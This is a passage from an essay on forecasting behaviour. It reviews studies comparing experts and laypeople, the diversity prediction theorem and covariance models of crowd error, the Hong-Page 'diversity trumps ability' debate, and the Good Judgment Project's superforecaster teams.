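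Forecasters saw the average score in each of three treatments, with bonuses of zero, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the average score in each of the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academics, 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 workers from the same website who had not done the original job.

More distinguished academics did no better than others. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the least-cited academics were the most accurate. Academics who had written a paper on the idea behind a treatment predicted its effect no better than their colleagues did. The academics had expected highly cited researchers to do well and PhD students to do worse than they actually did.

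Academics as a group did forecast more accurately than undergraduates, MBA students and workers when accuracy was measured by the average distance between forecast and result. The workers' main mistake was to predict too little effort across the 15 treatments. A quarter of them gave forecasts that averaged at least 200 points too low, and almost no academics did so. DellaVigna and Pope think the survey's design may have contributed, because forecasters moved a slider that started towards the low end.

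The workers did much better when their predictions were scored only on how they ranked the treatments. Suppose three treatments produce averages of 1,600, 1,800 and 2,000 points. A worker who predicts 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 is wrong by 200 points each time but has the order right. An academic who predicts 1,600, 1,950 and 1,900 is wrong by only 83 points on average but puts the last two in the wrong order. An employer trying to find the most effective treatment would therefore do better to ask the worker, even though the academic predicts the amount of work more accurately.

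In most groups, individuals' predicted order correlated with the true order at about 0.4, with PhD students slightly higher. Averaging the forecasts within each group raised the correlation to about 0.8 or more. The workers' averaged forecast reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

The larger number of workers does not explain the gap. DellaVigna and Pope drew 10,000 random samples of 208 workers, to match the number of academics, and the average correlation was still 0.94.

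The small number of treatments is a more serious problem. With 15 treatments, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (15 × 224) = 1 − Σd²/560,

where d is the difference between a treatment's predicted and true rank. Suppose a group has a perfect ranking except that one treatment is nine places too low. Nine other treatments each move up one place to make room, so Σd² is 81 + 9 = 90 and the correlation is 0.84. One bad mistake about one treatment could therefore account for a score like the academics'. They did make one mistake much larger than the rest, about a treatment with very low pay, where their average forecast was more than 200 points out. With a different set of 15 treatments, the two crowds might have come out level.

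The workers' experience may have helped them a little in ranking the treatments so well, but the results can be explained without it. As members of the population under study, they know what it is like to do a dull job for a dollar, and whether a few extra cents are worth the extra effort. But the crowds of undergraduates and PhD students ranked the treatments almost as well, and most of these students presumably did not make money this way. Academics who had used the website for their own research were no more accurate than academics who had not. Membership should also have helped workers judge how hard other workers would press the keys in general, but that was what they got wrong.

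The experiment also included a rough test of careful reasoning. One of the 15 treatments paid 4 cents per 100 points, and anyone who thought about it could estimate the result closely from the scores for 1 cent and 10 cents. Forecasters who did well on this question also predicted the other 14 treatments more accurately. This relationship was especially strong among the workers, and those who did best on the 4-cent question were nearly as accurate overall as the academics. As in the Jordanian study, people who worked through a simple problem properly were better at predicting others. Measures of this kind were less useful for predicting who would rank the treatments correctly, so they may partly reflect care with numbers.

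### Forecasting attempts to change behaviour

Pressing keys for a bonus is artificial, whereas governments usually want to know whether a policy or message will change something people already do. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) brings together forecasts for 100 research projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the relevant field again made no difference. Forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the researchers found. More confident forecasters were less accurate, although in the key-pressing study confidence was weakly associated with greater accuracy among students and workers.

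The size of the academics' advantage depends on what they have to predict. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), Dimant, Clemente and colleagues studied a case close to the health ministry's. In an earlier experiment, researchers had shown 4,931 American Republicans and Democrats either a plain message about masks or one of seven messages meant to persuade them, such as an appeal to patriotic duty or to scientific evidence. None of the seven reliably changed people's attitudes, their intention to wear a mask, or their willingness to sign a pledge or share it. Dimant and colleagues asked 1,034 people to predict these results, including academics, behavioural science practitioners (who design such messages for a living) and a larger group of laypeople.

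Academics and practitioners were clearly more accurate than laypeople, even after Dimant and colleagues controlled for age, sex, nationality and political ideology. But all the groups overestimated how well the messages would work. The true effects were close to zero, so someone who answered "no difference" to every question would have done very well. Much of the experts' advantage may therefore have come from having seen other messages fail. This is useful knowledge about the public, but a forecaster can have it without understanding why people refuse to wear masks.

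The forecasters as a whole could not tell the better messages from the worse ones. Across 56 combinations of message, outcome and party, the correlation between the average forecast and the result was −0.03, although the effects were so small that there was little difference to detect. The forecasters predicted existing views much better. The correlation was 0.82 when they predicted how Republicans and Democrats who had seen only the plain message would respond. This correlation is based on only eight averages, but it fits the idea that it is easier to learn what a group thinks than what would change its mind.

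Belonging to a party did not seem to help much either, as forecasters' own party made little difference to their estimates for either side. On this question, at least, adding a Republican to a team of Democrats would not have been enough to correct the team's estimates.

Experts and laypeople can also make the same mistake. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, ran an experiment with 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, who had already had their first course of Covid-19 vaccine. Text reminders raised the share who got a booster within 30 days by about one percentage point, from roughly 5% to 6%. Reminders that also offered a free taxi ride to the pharmacy and back raised it by 0.97 points, compared with 1.01 points for similar reminders without the offer.

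Laypeople and behavioural scientists with PhDs both wrongly predicted that the free ride would do more than the other reminders. They had some reason to, since people who live further from a vaccination site are less likely to get vaccinated. But Milkman and colleagues point out that earlier cash rewards had not measurably increased vaccination in the United States, even though anyone who needed a ride could have paid for one with the cash. These customers had also already been vaccinated before. A forecaster could have predicted the result from these facts without any special knowledge of how the customers thought. Adding laypeople to a panel of behavioural scientists probably wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because the laypeople expected the same thing.

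### Different experts, different mistakes

Practical experience and academic knowledge may help in different ways. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared how well academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted which interventions would strengthen Americans' support for democracy. Both expert groups predicted more accurately than the public. Academics correctly identified more of the interventions that failed, while practitioners correctly identified more of those that worked.

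Part of this difference may come from optimism. Suppose 20 out of 100 interventions work. Someone who knows nothing about the individual interventions could identify all 20 successes, but none of the 80 failures, by predicting that everything will work. Predicting that nothing will work would do the reverse. But Chu and colleagues also found that practitioners were better at identifying the very best interventions and academics at identifying the worst, so the two groups may also have known different things. An organisation that can test many ideas would want the practitioners' list of promising ones, while one that would be ruined by a single failure might prefer the academics' warnings.

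*When Predicting Climate-Relevant Intervention Effectiveness, Academics Outperform the Public* also found an advantage for academics. It asked 242 academics and 574 members of the public to predict how well 11 interventions would change outcomes including people's beliefs about climate change and their support for climate policies. According to the paper's full title, however, the academics did not beat a simple heuristic, or rule of thumb, so predicting better than the public may not take much expertise.

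In politics, even that advantage can disappear. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), these professionals were no better than members of the public at predicting which of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues would persuade voters. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected larger effects on average, but once Broockman and colleagues corrected for this, the professionals had no meaningful advantage.

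In the key-pressing study, experts were similarly better at judging the size of effects but no better at ranking them. This makes sense if experts mainly learn how much people usually change. Knowing that political messages rarely move opinion by much improves a forecast about every message, but it does not help predict which of two messages will move opinion more.

### Politicians who misjudge the public

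Studies of politicians and officials show educated, informed people making large mistakes about public opinion, so they seem at first to be the best evidence for the claim. In surveys published by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron in 2018, 3,765 American state-level politicians estimated their constituents' support for policies on nine issues. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more.

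Projection could explain why Republican politicians overestimated support for conservative policies, but not why Democrats did too, since projection should have led Democrats to overestimate support for liberal ones. Broockman and Skovron suggest that the politicians heard from an unrepresentative part of the public, because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators. If so, the politicians could have reasoned perfectly well from what they heard and still been wrong, unless somebody pointed out who was contacting them.

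Projection appears more clearly in a 2024 study by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira of a large group of American lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and others who influence policy without standing for election. These people misjudged public opinion about as badly as politicians did. They tended to think that the public agreed with them, whatever their own views, so their errors, unlike the politicians', did not lean in one political direction. The pattern held across parties and occupations.

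A team of careful reasoners might make this mistake by treating its own members as a sample of the public. But neither pair of researchers tested how well the politicians or officials reasoned. A successful politician may need ambition, stamina and party loyalty more than good calibration, and a lobbyist may have the job because of who they know. The studies therefore cannot show whether the most rational members of these groups judged the public better or worse than the others did.

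Social distance is a more natural explanation than rationality. Officials in a capital city mostly talk to other people who work in politics, and they are usually richer and better educated than the people they are trying to understand. The friends they learn from are therefore a biased sample, and when those friends are no help, the officials project their own opinions, which are also unusual. A careful reasoner who drove a bus would meet very different people.

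Even social distance may not explain much of why people misjudge others. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues reported in 2023 that politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland often misjudged what most voters wanted and were hardly better at judging it than ordinary citizens. Ordinary citizens are usually closer to the average voter than politicians are, but they also know a limited number of people and may assume that others agree with them.

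Researchers would have to measure reasoning and social position in the same people to separate the two explanations. For example, they could ask several hundred civil servants to estimate public support for 30 policies, give them a calibration test, and record how varied their friends and neighbours are. If rationality itself made people worse at these estimates, better-calibrated civil servants would make larger errors than colleagues with similar social lives. If social distance were the problem, calibration would make little difference and errors would depend more on how varied their acquaintances were. The studies of social psychological skill and the 4-cent question both suggest that good reasoners would make smaller errors, but neither study included people in such positions.

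### Individuals and crowds

Most of the evidence about individuals is against step 2. People who reason more carefully seem to be slightly better at predicting others. Academics often judge the size of an effect more accurately than laypeople do, though deeper expertise in a field adds little. So an organisation that could ask only one person about public behaviour would have no reason to avoid a good reasoner.

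A crowd can still have a weakness that studying its members individually would not reveal. DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts of academics in groups of different sizes and measured how far each average was from the actual result.

| Academics in the average | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| 208 | 93 |

The first few extra people make a large difference, while the last 188 remove only 6 points of error. DellaVigna and Pope's model explains why by treating each forecast as the true result plus three kinds of error: a mistake about that treatment shared by all forecasters in the group, a personal tendency to guess too high or too low, and random noise. Averaging the forecasts cancels most of the noise but none of the shared mistake, however many people are in the group. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that a shared mistake might come from a common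 misreading of earlier research. People with the same training could be expected to share this sort of error.

The workers shared a different kind of error. The model divides forecasters into an accurate type, whose guesses are on average 24.9 points too low, and a less accurate type, whose guesses are on average 193.2 points too low. It puts 89% of academics but only 32% of workers in the accurate type. On these figures, forecasts would average about 43 points too low for academics and about 139 points too low for workers. Asking more workers would not reduce this error, but anyone who knew about it could add 139 points to every forecast. Adding the same amount to each forecast would not change the workers' ranking of the treatments, which was excellent.

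Less expert people can therefore have useful information that doesn't show up in their individual scores. A manager who judged the workers only by the size of their errors would have missed their nearly perfect ranking. But experts and laypeople erred in the same direction about the free rides, so this doesn't happen every time.

Selecting forecasters for skill did not obviously harm the crowd's accuracy in the key-pressing study. DellaVigna and Pope used signs such as accuracy on other treatments to pick the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. Individually, these students were 15% more accurate than the academics, and their lead grew when each group's forecasts were averaged. If selection had left the students with the same blind spots, averaging should have reduced their lead. But DellaVigna and Pope chose them for accuracy on the same kind of question, and a team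 chosen with reasoning puzzles might perform differently. None of these studies compared how well a crowd selected for rationality and a random crowd of the same size predict the public's reaction to something it resents.

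## When does adding less able but different people improve a group?

According to the mathematics of averaging, whether a random or mixed crowd predicts better than one selected for rationality depends on how large the group is and whether the newcomers make the same mistakes as the people already in it.

### Accuracy and disagreement

Suppose that 40% of the public will accept a free flu vaccine, and that three careful reasoners predict 60%, 62% and 64%. Their average is 62%, which is 22 points too high, so its squared error is 22² = 484. Their individual squared errors are 400, 484 and 576, which average about 487. Averaging the predictions barely reduces the error because they are so similar.

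The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page made popular, gives the exact relation:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. Here it is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. Subtracting it from the forecasts' average squared error, 486.7, gives the squared error of their mean, 484.

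The proof takes a few lines. Write G for the true value, gᵢ for the forecast of person i and m for the mean forecast. Each person's error has two parts:

gᵢ − G = (gᵢ − m) + (m − G)

Squaring both sides gives

(gᵢ − G)² = (gᵢ − m)² + 2(gᵢ − m)(m − G) + (m − G)²

Averaging over everyone in the group removes the middle term, because the distances above and below the mean cancel. The average individual squared error then equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem. It is true of any set of numbers, so no experiment could refute it. It also applies to Brier scores. If two people give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to something that doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53. The variance of their forecasts is 0.04, and their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49, which is 0.53 minus 0.04.

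The theorem explains how a worse forecaster can improve a group. The group could replace the person who predicted 64% with someone who predicts 10% or someone who predicts 90%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 486.7 | 2.7 | 484 |
| 60, 62, 10 | 44 | 594.7 | 578.7 | 16 |
| 60, 62, 90 | 70.7 | 1,128 | 187.6 | 940.4 |

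The newcomer who says 10% is off by 30 points, while the person who left was off by 24, yet the crowd's error falls almost to zero. The newcomer who says 90% also makes the group much more diverse, but nearly doubles the crowd's error. The 10% forecast helps because it is wrong in the opposite direction from the others.

If the three careful reasoners add a fourth member, anyone who predicts less than 62% will improve their average. Even someone who predicts that nobody will accept the vaccine would lower the average to 46.5%, for a squared error of about 42. But the team cannot know in advance that a lower prediction will help. If the true share were 80%, the same newcomer would raise the squared error from 324 to about 1,122.

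A crowd's squared error can never exceed its members' average squared error, so accurate members guarantee an accurate crowd. High diversity does not guarantee this, even though the formula subtracts diversity from the average error, because a change that increases diversity may increase the average error by more.

Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, looked for a link between diversity and accuracy in guesses by Brazilian students. For a jar of 636 sweets, 105 students guessed 531 on average. Another 139 students guessed, on average, that a 22.4 cm strip of paper was 22.0 cm long and that a 784-page book had 561 pages. They then drew thousands of random subgroups from the guesses. If diversity reliably reduced error, diversity and error would have a strong negative correlation across these subgroups. The correlation for the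 jar was between −0.005 and 0.07, depending on the size of the subgroups, and for the strip it ranged from 0.28 in groups of 10 to −0.11 in groups of 60.

The amount of disagreement within a subgroup barely predicted its accuracy. But the subgroups differed only by chance, and all of them came from a pool of students who tended to guess too low. The experiment did not test the effect of adding people who tend to guess too high.

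When professional economists disagreed more, their collective forecast tended to be less accurate. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analysed about 50 years of forecasts of the size of the American economy. The correlation between the spread of the forecasts and the crowd's error was 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. Some quarters are harder to predict, and in those quarters economists both disagree more and miss by more, so the correlation does not mean that diversity did harm. Reia and Fontanari found a stronger correlation, between 0.37 and 0.44, when they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who did not tend to guess too high or too low.

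The theorem also does not imply that the crowd's average is more accurate than most of its members. In one survey of 39 economists, 85% did better than the average forecast because four extreme forecasts had skewed it.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The theorem describes one question after the answer is known. Someone choosing a team needs to know what error to expect over many questions. Let eᵢ be the error of person i. Suppose that each person's squared error averages V, and that the product of two people's errors, eᵢeⱼ, averages C. The error of the crowd is (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n. Squaring the sum produces n squared errors and n(n − 1) products of different people's errors, so the expected squared error is

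[nV + n(n − 1)C] ÷ n² = V/n + (1 − 1/n)C

If each person's errors average out to zero, V is the error variance and C is the error covariance. C is positive when people tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. If everyone also errs in the same direction on average, as the students did with the sweets, this shared bias increases both V and C.

As the group grows, V/n shrinks towards zero and the rest approaches C. Even a thousand similar forecasters cannot get below C, however good each of them is. This explains why DellaVigna and Pope found that the last 188 academics improved the average so little. It also explains why larger groups of students were less likely to come close to the number of sweets in the jar, since averaging more guesses brought the answer closer to their shared mistake. A random group of five had a 14% chance of coming within 5% of the true number,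 larger groups had a smaller chance, and the full crowd was 16.5% out.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the formula holds even when the members of a pool differ in accuracy. V and C are then averages across the pool, and the formula gives the average error of all possible groups of size n. They applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. For the shortest-range forecasts, the correlation between two economists' errors (C/V) was 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts cut the squared error by about 16% compared with a single forecaster, and averaging 15 cut it by 18.5%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%.

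Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first five to ten people, as long as the people added are similar to those already there. According to the formula, moving from 10 forecasters to 11 gains only 1.8% as much as moving from one to two.

### Mixing two kinds of forecaster

Now suppose that rational and ordinary people make different mistakes. For illustration, let rational members have V = 1 and C = 0.5, let ordinary members have V = 4 and C = 0.3, and let the covariance between a rational and an ordinary member be 0.1. An ordinary member's typical squared error is then four times as large as a rational member's, but ordinary members share less of their error with one another.

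A purely rational group of n people has an expected squared error of 0.5 + 0.5/n, and a purely ordinary one has 0.3 + 3.7/n. The two are equal at n = 16, and the ordinary group wins above that. For a mixed group, add up the squared errors and products for every pair. With 25 members of each kind, this gives

(25 × 1 + 600 × 0.5 + 25 × 4 + 600 × 0.3 + 1,250 × 0.1) ÷ 2,500 = 0.292

| Group size | All rational | All ordinary | Half and half | Best mixture |
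|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 1.225 | 0.775 | 0.625 (all rational) |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.670 | 0.460 | 0.454 (6 rational, 4 ordinary) |
| 16 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.381 | 0.381 (8 of each) |
| 50 | 0.510 | 0.374 | 0.292 | 0.284 (19 rational, 31 ordinary) |
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.233 (one third rational) |

In a group of four, replacing two rational members with ordinary ones makes the forecast worse. In a group of 50, replacing half the members cuts the error by more than two fifths. The diversity prediction theorem explains the difference. In both cases, the swap raises the average individual squared error from 1 to 2.5, so the group's error falls only if the expected variance of the forecasts rises by more than 1.5. It rises by 1.35 in the group of four and by about 1.72 in the group of 50.

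Lamberson and Page (2012) derived the general result in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*. Their model assumes several types of forecaster, whose errors covary more within a type than between types. The most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors covary least with one another should be the majority in a large one. In the example, the group should be mostly rational below 16 members and mostly ordinary above that.

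In a very large group, individual accuracy drops out of the calculation altogether. If a share p of the members is rational, the expected squared error approaches

p² × C(rational) + (1 − p)² × C(ordinary) + 2p(1 − p) × C(between)

Adding a few ordinary people to an all-rational crowd reduces this error whenever C(between) is below C(rational). In the example, C(between) is 0.1 and C(rational) is 0.5, so they help a great deal. But being different is not enough if the newcomers lean the same way as the crowd. In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing study, academics and workers both tended to predict too little effort, and the workers were much further off. Any mixture of two large crowds would have been in between, so adding workers without correcting for that lean would have made the academics' forecasts worse.

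The covariance of 0.1 favors the mixed group. It implies a correlation of only 0.05 between the errors of a rational and an ordinary member, whereas the economists' errors had correlations of 0.58 or more. Part of that high correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen, which do not affect which group is best. Suppose that unpredictable vaccine scares add 1 to everyone's expected squared error. Because the scares affect all the forecasts equally, they also add 1 to every covariance and to every group's expected squared error. With 50 people, the mixed group's error would still be lower than the rational group's (1.292 compared with 1.51), but by 14% instead of 43%.

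The mixed group of four also does worse partly because everyone's forecast counts equally. If the two rational members got 38% of the weight each and the two ordinary members 12% each, the expected squared error would be about 0.59, slightly lower than for four equally weighted rational members. But choosing those weights requires good estimates of the variances and covariances. Diebold and colleagues note that simple averages tend to perform surprisingly well in practice, even though they are not optimal in general.

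Davis-Stober and colleagues also allow for biased forecasters. They show in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015) that diversity of forecasts trades off linearly against accuracy when choosing members for a large group. A manager can therefore accept a less accurate person who adds enough diversity, and the rate of exchange is the same however diverse the group already is. But the manager still has to find out how the newcomer's errors relate to everyone else's, which a reasoning test alone can't show.

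### When the group can test its answers

A forecasting team cannot check its members' guesses until the event has happened, so it averages them. A team designing an engine can test each design and keep the best one. Hong and Page (2004) make the most famous argument for choosing diverse people over able ones in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their argument concerns work like engine design, where a team can test its options.

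Hong and Page give the example of an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants, all of them capable, with scores from 60% to 90%, and must decide whether to hire the 20 highest scorers or 20 at random. They describe each problem solver by a perspective (a way of representing the possible solutions) and a heuristic (a rule for moving from one solution to another). Two people who represent an engine differently, or who try different changes to it, will get stuck at different designs.

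In their main simulation, all the solvers shared the same perspective and differed only in their heuristics. There were 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver's heuristic was a list of three different jumps, each from 1 to 12 steps. For example, a solver with the list (2, 5, 11) that starts at point 100 first checks point 102 and moves there if the value is higher. From wherever it now stands, it tries a jump of 5, then one of 11, then 2 again, and it stops when none of its jumps leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

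The solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find an improvement. Hong and Page compared groups of the individually best solvers with groups picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

| Group | Score of the best solvers | Score of random solvers | Diversity of the best | Diversity of the random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
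| 20 solvers, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 solvers, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Diversity here is the average share of positions in which two solvers' lists differ. The best solvers tended to have the same jumps, so when one got stuck, the others usually did too. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

However, the random solvers were only slightly less able than the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones 85.6. Because these averages differ by only 1.5 points, the simulation provides little evidence about adding people who are much worse at the task.

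### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. Its solvers never exchange a solution for a worse one, and a solver who has stopped gains nothing by trying again. There is one best solution, and the theorem makes three further assumptions:

1. The problem is difficult, so no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
2. The solvers are diverse, so whenever the group is at any other solution, at least one solver in the population will move away from it.
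3. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem concerns two groups of N₁ solvers. One is drawn at random from the population, allowing repeats. The other consists of the best N₁ solvers from a separate, larger draw of N. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are values of N₁ and N for which the random group outperforms the selected one.

The proof first shows that a large enough random group has enough kinds of solver that someone can always make progress until the group reaches the best solution, wherever it starts. It then shows that when N is large enough, the larger draw contains enough copies of the single best solver to fill every place in the selected group. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so this group performs no better than one solver alone, and by the first assumption one solver sometimes fails.

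*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of this. It has four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three solvers, here called Ann, Ben and Cat. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting value.

| Start | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
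| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Ann is the best solver, but she gets stuck at 0.5, and so would a hundred copies of her. If Ben joins her, he moves the group from 0.5 to 0.75 and she takes it from there to 1, so together they always reach the best solution. Two less able people, Ben and Cat, can also beat Ann without her help, judged by the average score used in the theorem. They end at 0.75 from every start except 1, for an average of 0.8125, compared with Ann's 0.75. Romaniega writes that a group without Ann could not outperform her in this example, but that is true only if reaching the best solution is all that counts.

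### Objections and replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated. Hong and Page took their second assumption to mean that somebody can always improve on the current solution. But if two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving on it. In Thompson's counterexample, one solver keeps moving the group to a second-rate solution and another keeps moving it to a different, equally bad one. The theorem holds if no two solutions can have the same value.

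Thompson's more serious objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already imply that the whole population always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails, so a large enough random group obviously beats copies of the best solver. The theorem also doesn't apply to hiring. In Thompson's example, the population has six solvers, and the theorem would compare 50 random draws with the best 50 of 10,000 draws. The selected group would almost certainly be 50 copies of one solver, whereas an employer choosing 20 people from 1,000 applicants gets 20 different people, even if they think alike.

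Romaniega points out that, under the theorem's assumptions, a million Einsteins would be no more useful than one, although in reality they could divide up the work. The comparison also depends on drawing the two groups separately. If both came from the same pool of N solvers, the random group might lack someone it needed, and the theorem's guarantee could fail. Two solvers can also succeed in different places and still have the same average, so Hong and Page are wrong that there will be a single best solver whenever no two solutions have equal values. Together, two such solvers may find the best solution every time, and then no random group can beat them.

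The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem and doesn't meet its conditions. Thompson points out that once a group reaches the second-highest point on the circle, it can improve only by moving to the highest. With jumps of up to 20 steps on a circle of 2,000 points, there is about a 1% chance that the highest point is within reach. If it isn't, every solver in the population is stuck.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's results but explained them differently. Computer scientists have long known that choosing at random can improve an algorithm, so perhaps the random groups did better because they were random. To test this, Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

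Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the measure was at fault. It treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although solvers with these lists can make exactly the same jumps. Having many different jumps to try is what helps a group. Groups that Grim and colleagues built to include as many different jumps as possible clearly outperformed random groups.

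In one of their examples, the nine best solvers used only five of the 12 possible jumps between them, and every one of them had jumps 4 and 12. Nine random solvers would have about 11 of the 12 between them on average, since the chance that all nine lack a particular jump is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. This reply seems to answer the claim that randomness produced the result. It does not answer the charge that the theorem is trivial, but Grim and colleagues regard the simulation as the main evidence anyway.

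### When experts win

Another peculiarity of the simulation matters more for choosing people. Every point on the circle has a random value, so a solver's success on one circle doesn't predict its success on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest calling the top solvers "luckiest" rather than "best". A livestock expert's skill, by contrast, should carry over from one herd to another.

Grim and colleagues first repeated the original experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random circles. Random groups averaged 94.82 and groups of the best solvers averaged 92.53, with the random groups winning 97.6% of the time. They then made the circles smoother by giving random values to only some points and joining these with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Many real problems are like this. For example, slightly more salt barely changes how a soup tastes. The smoothing factor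 is the average distance between the points with random values.

On smoother circles, the same solvers tended to do well repeatedly. At a smoothing factor of 5, nearly all of the top solvers had a jump of 1, which lets a solver climb a slope step by step, and nearly all had a jump of 12, which can carry it across a valley. This looks more like expertise. Diversity also lost its advantage on smoother circles. Above a smoothing factor of 4, groups of the best solvers beat random groups, but only slightly. At a factor of 6, the best solvers' groups averaged 0.760 and the random groups 0.756, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

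Other changes restored the random groups' advantage. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best solvers won when the longest jump was 12, but random groups won when it was 24. As a rough rule, random groups did better when the longest jump was at least three times the smoothing factor. They also gained when everyone searched at once from the same point and the group then moved to the best point anyone had found.

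Groups of the best solvers did better than groups of random solvers when the groups were small, but worse when they were large. The same was true of averaged forecasts. Groups that combined the best solvers with random ones often did better than either, though this depended on how the members worked together.

These results rule out any general law that diversity beats ability, or the reverse. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) are more sceptical. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, they repeated and analysed Hong and Page's simulations and concluded that the models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability, although it sometimes may. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson that holds despite all the objections. A relay coach should obviously pick the fastest runners, but Hong and Page showed that choosing the best individuals is not automatically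 right for every kind of teamwork.

### Why search is different from forecasting

Even a flawless theorem about search would not settle whether a rational team should add ordinary people to improve its forecasts. Hong and Page's solvers can tell at once which of two solutions is better and never accept a worse one, so a useless member wastes some time but does no damage. When forecasts are averaged, every bad one affects the result. The person who predicted that 90% of the public would accept the vaccine nearly doubled the crowd's squared error, whereas a group that could check its answers would have ignored that prediction.

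Unlike search, averaging can give the right answer even when no member comes close to it. If one person predicts 20% and another 60%, their average is exactly right when the true share is 40%. Two solvers stuck at 20 and 60 would not find 40 unless one of them had a way to get there. A new member therefore helps a searching group by finding an improvement when the others are stuck, but helps an average by making errors that offset the others', and the same person may not do both.

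The evidence from people is also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction that diversity can beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

A forecasting team does some searching if its members talk before they give their numbers. The health ministry's team might list reasons why passengers would refuse to wear a mask, and a new member might add that many people copy whoever is sitting opposite. The others could check this by watching passengers on a few trains and, if they saw it happen, use it in their own forecasts, so a newcomer who is bad with probabilities could still help with this part of the work.

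But suppose the team has no quick way to check the newcomer's claim that passengers will take the rule as an insult. The careful reasoners must then judge the claim themselves, and they may reject it because they would not feel insulted. This cannot happen in Hong and Page's model, where all solvers agree on how good each solution is and recognise an improvement as soon as someone finds it.

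## How have groups chosen for forecasting skill performed?

The Good Judgment Project ran teams of the most accurate forecasters for three years. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams clearly outperformed every other group in the project. If good reasoners shared mistakes that spoiled their joint forecasts, such teams should have disappointed, and a larger, more mixed crowd might have beaten them.

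The project chose these people for past accuracy, not rationality, but the two tend to go together. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), scores on short tests of reasoning and numeracy were strongly related to how well people forecast. The project therefore indirectly tests what happens when an organisation fills a team with good reasoners.

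### How the tournament worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) explains that five university-based groups competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won each year. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year.

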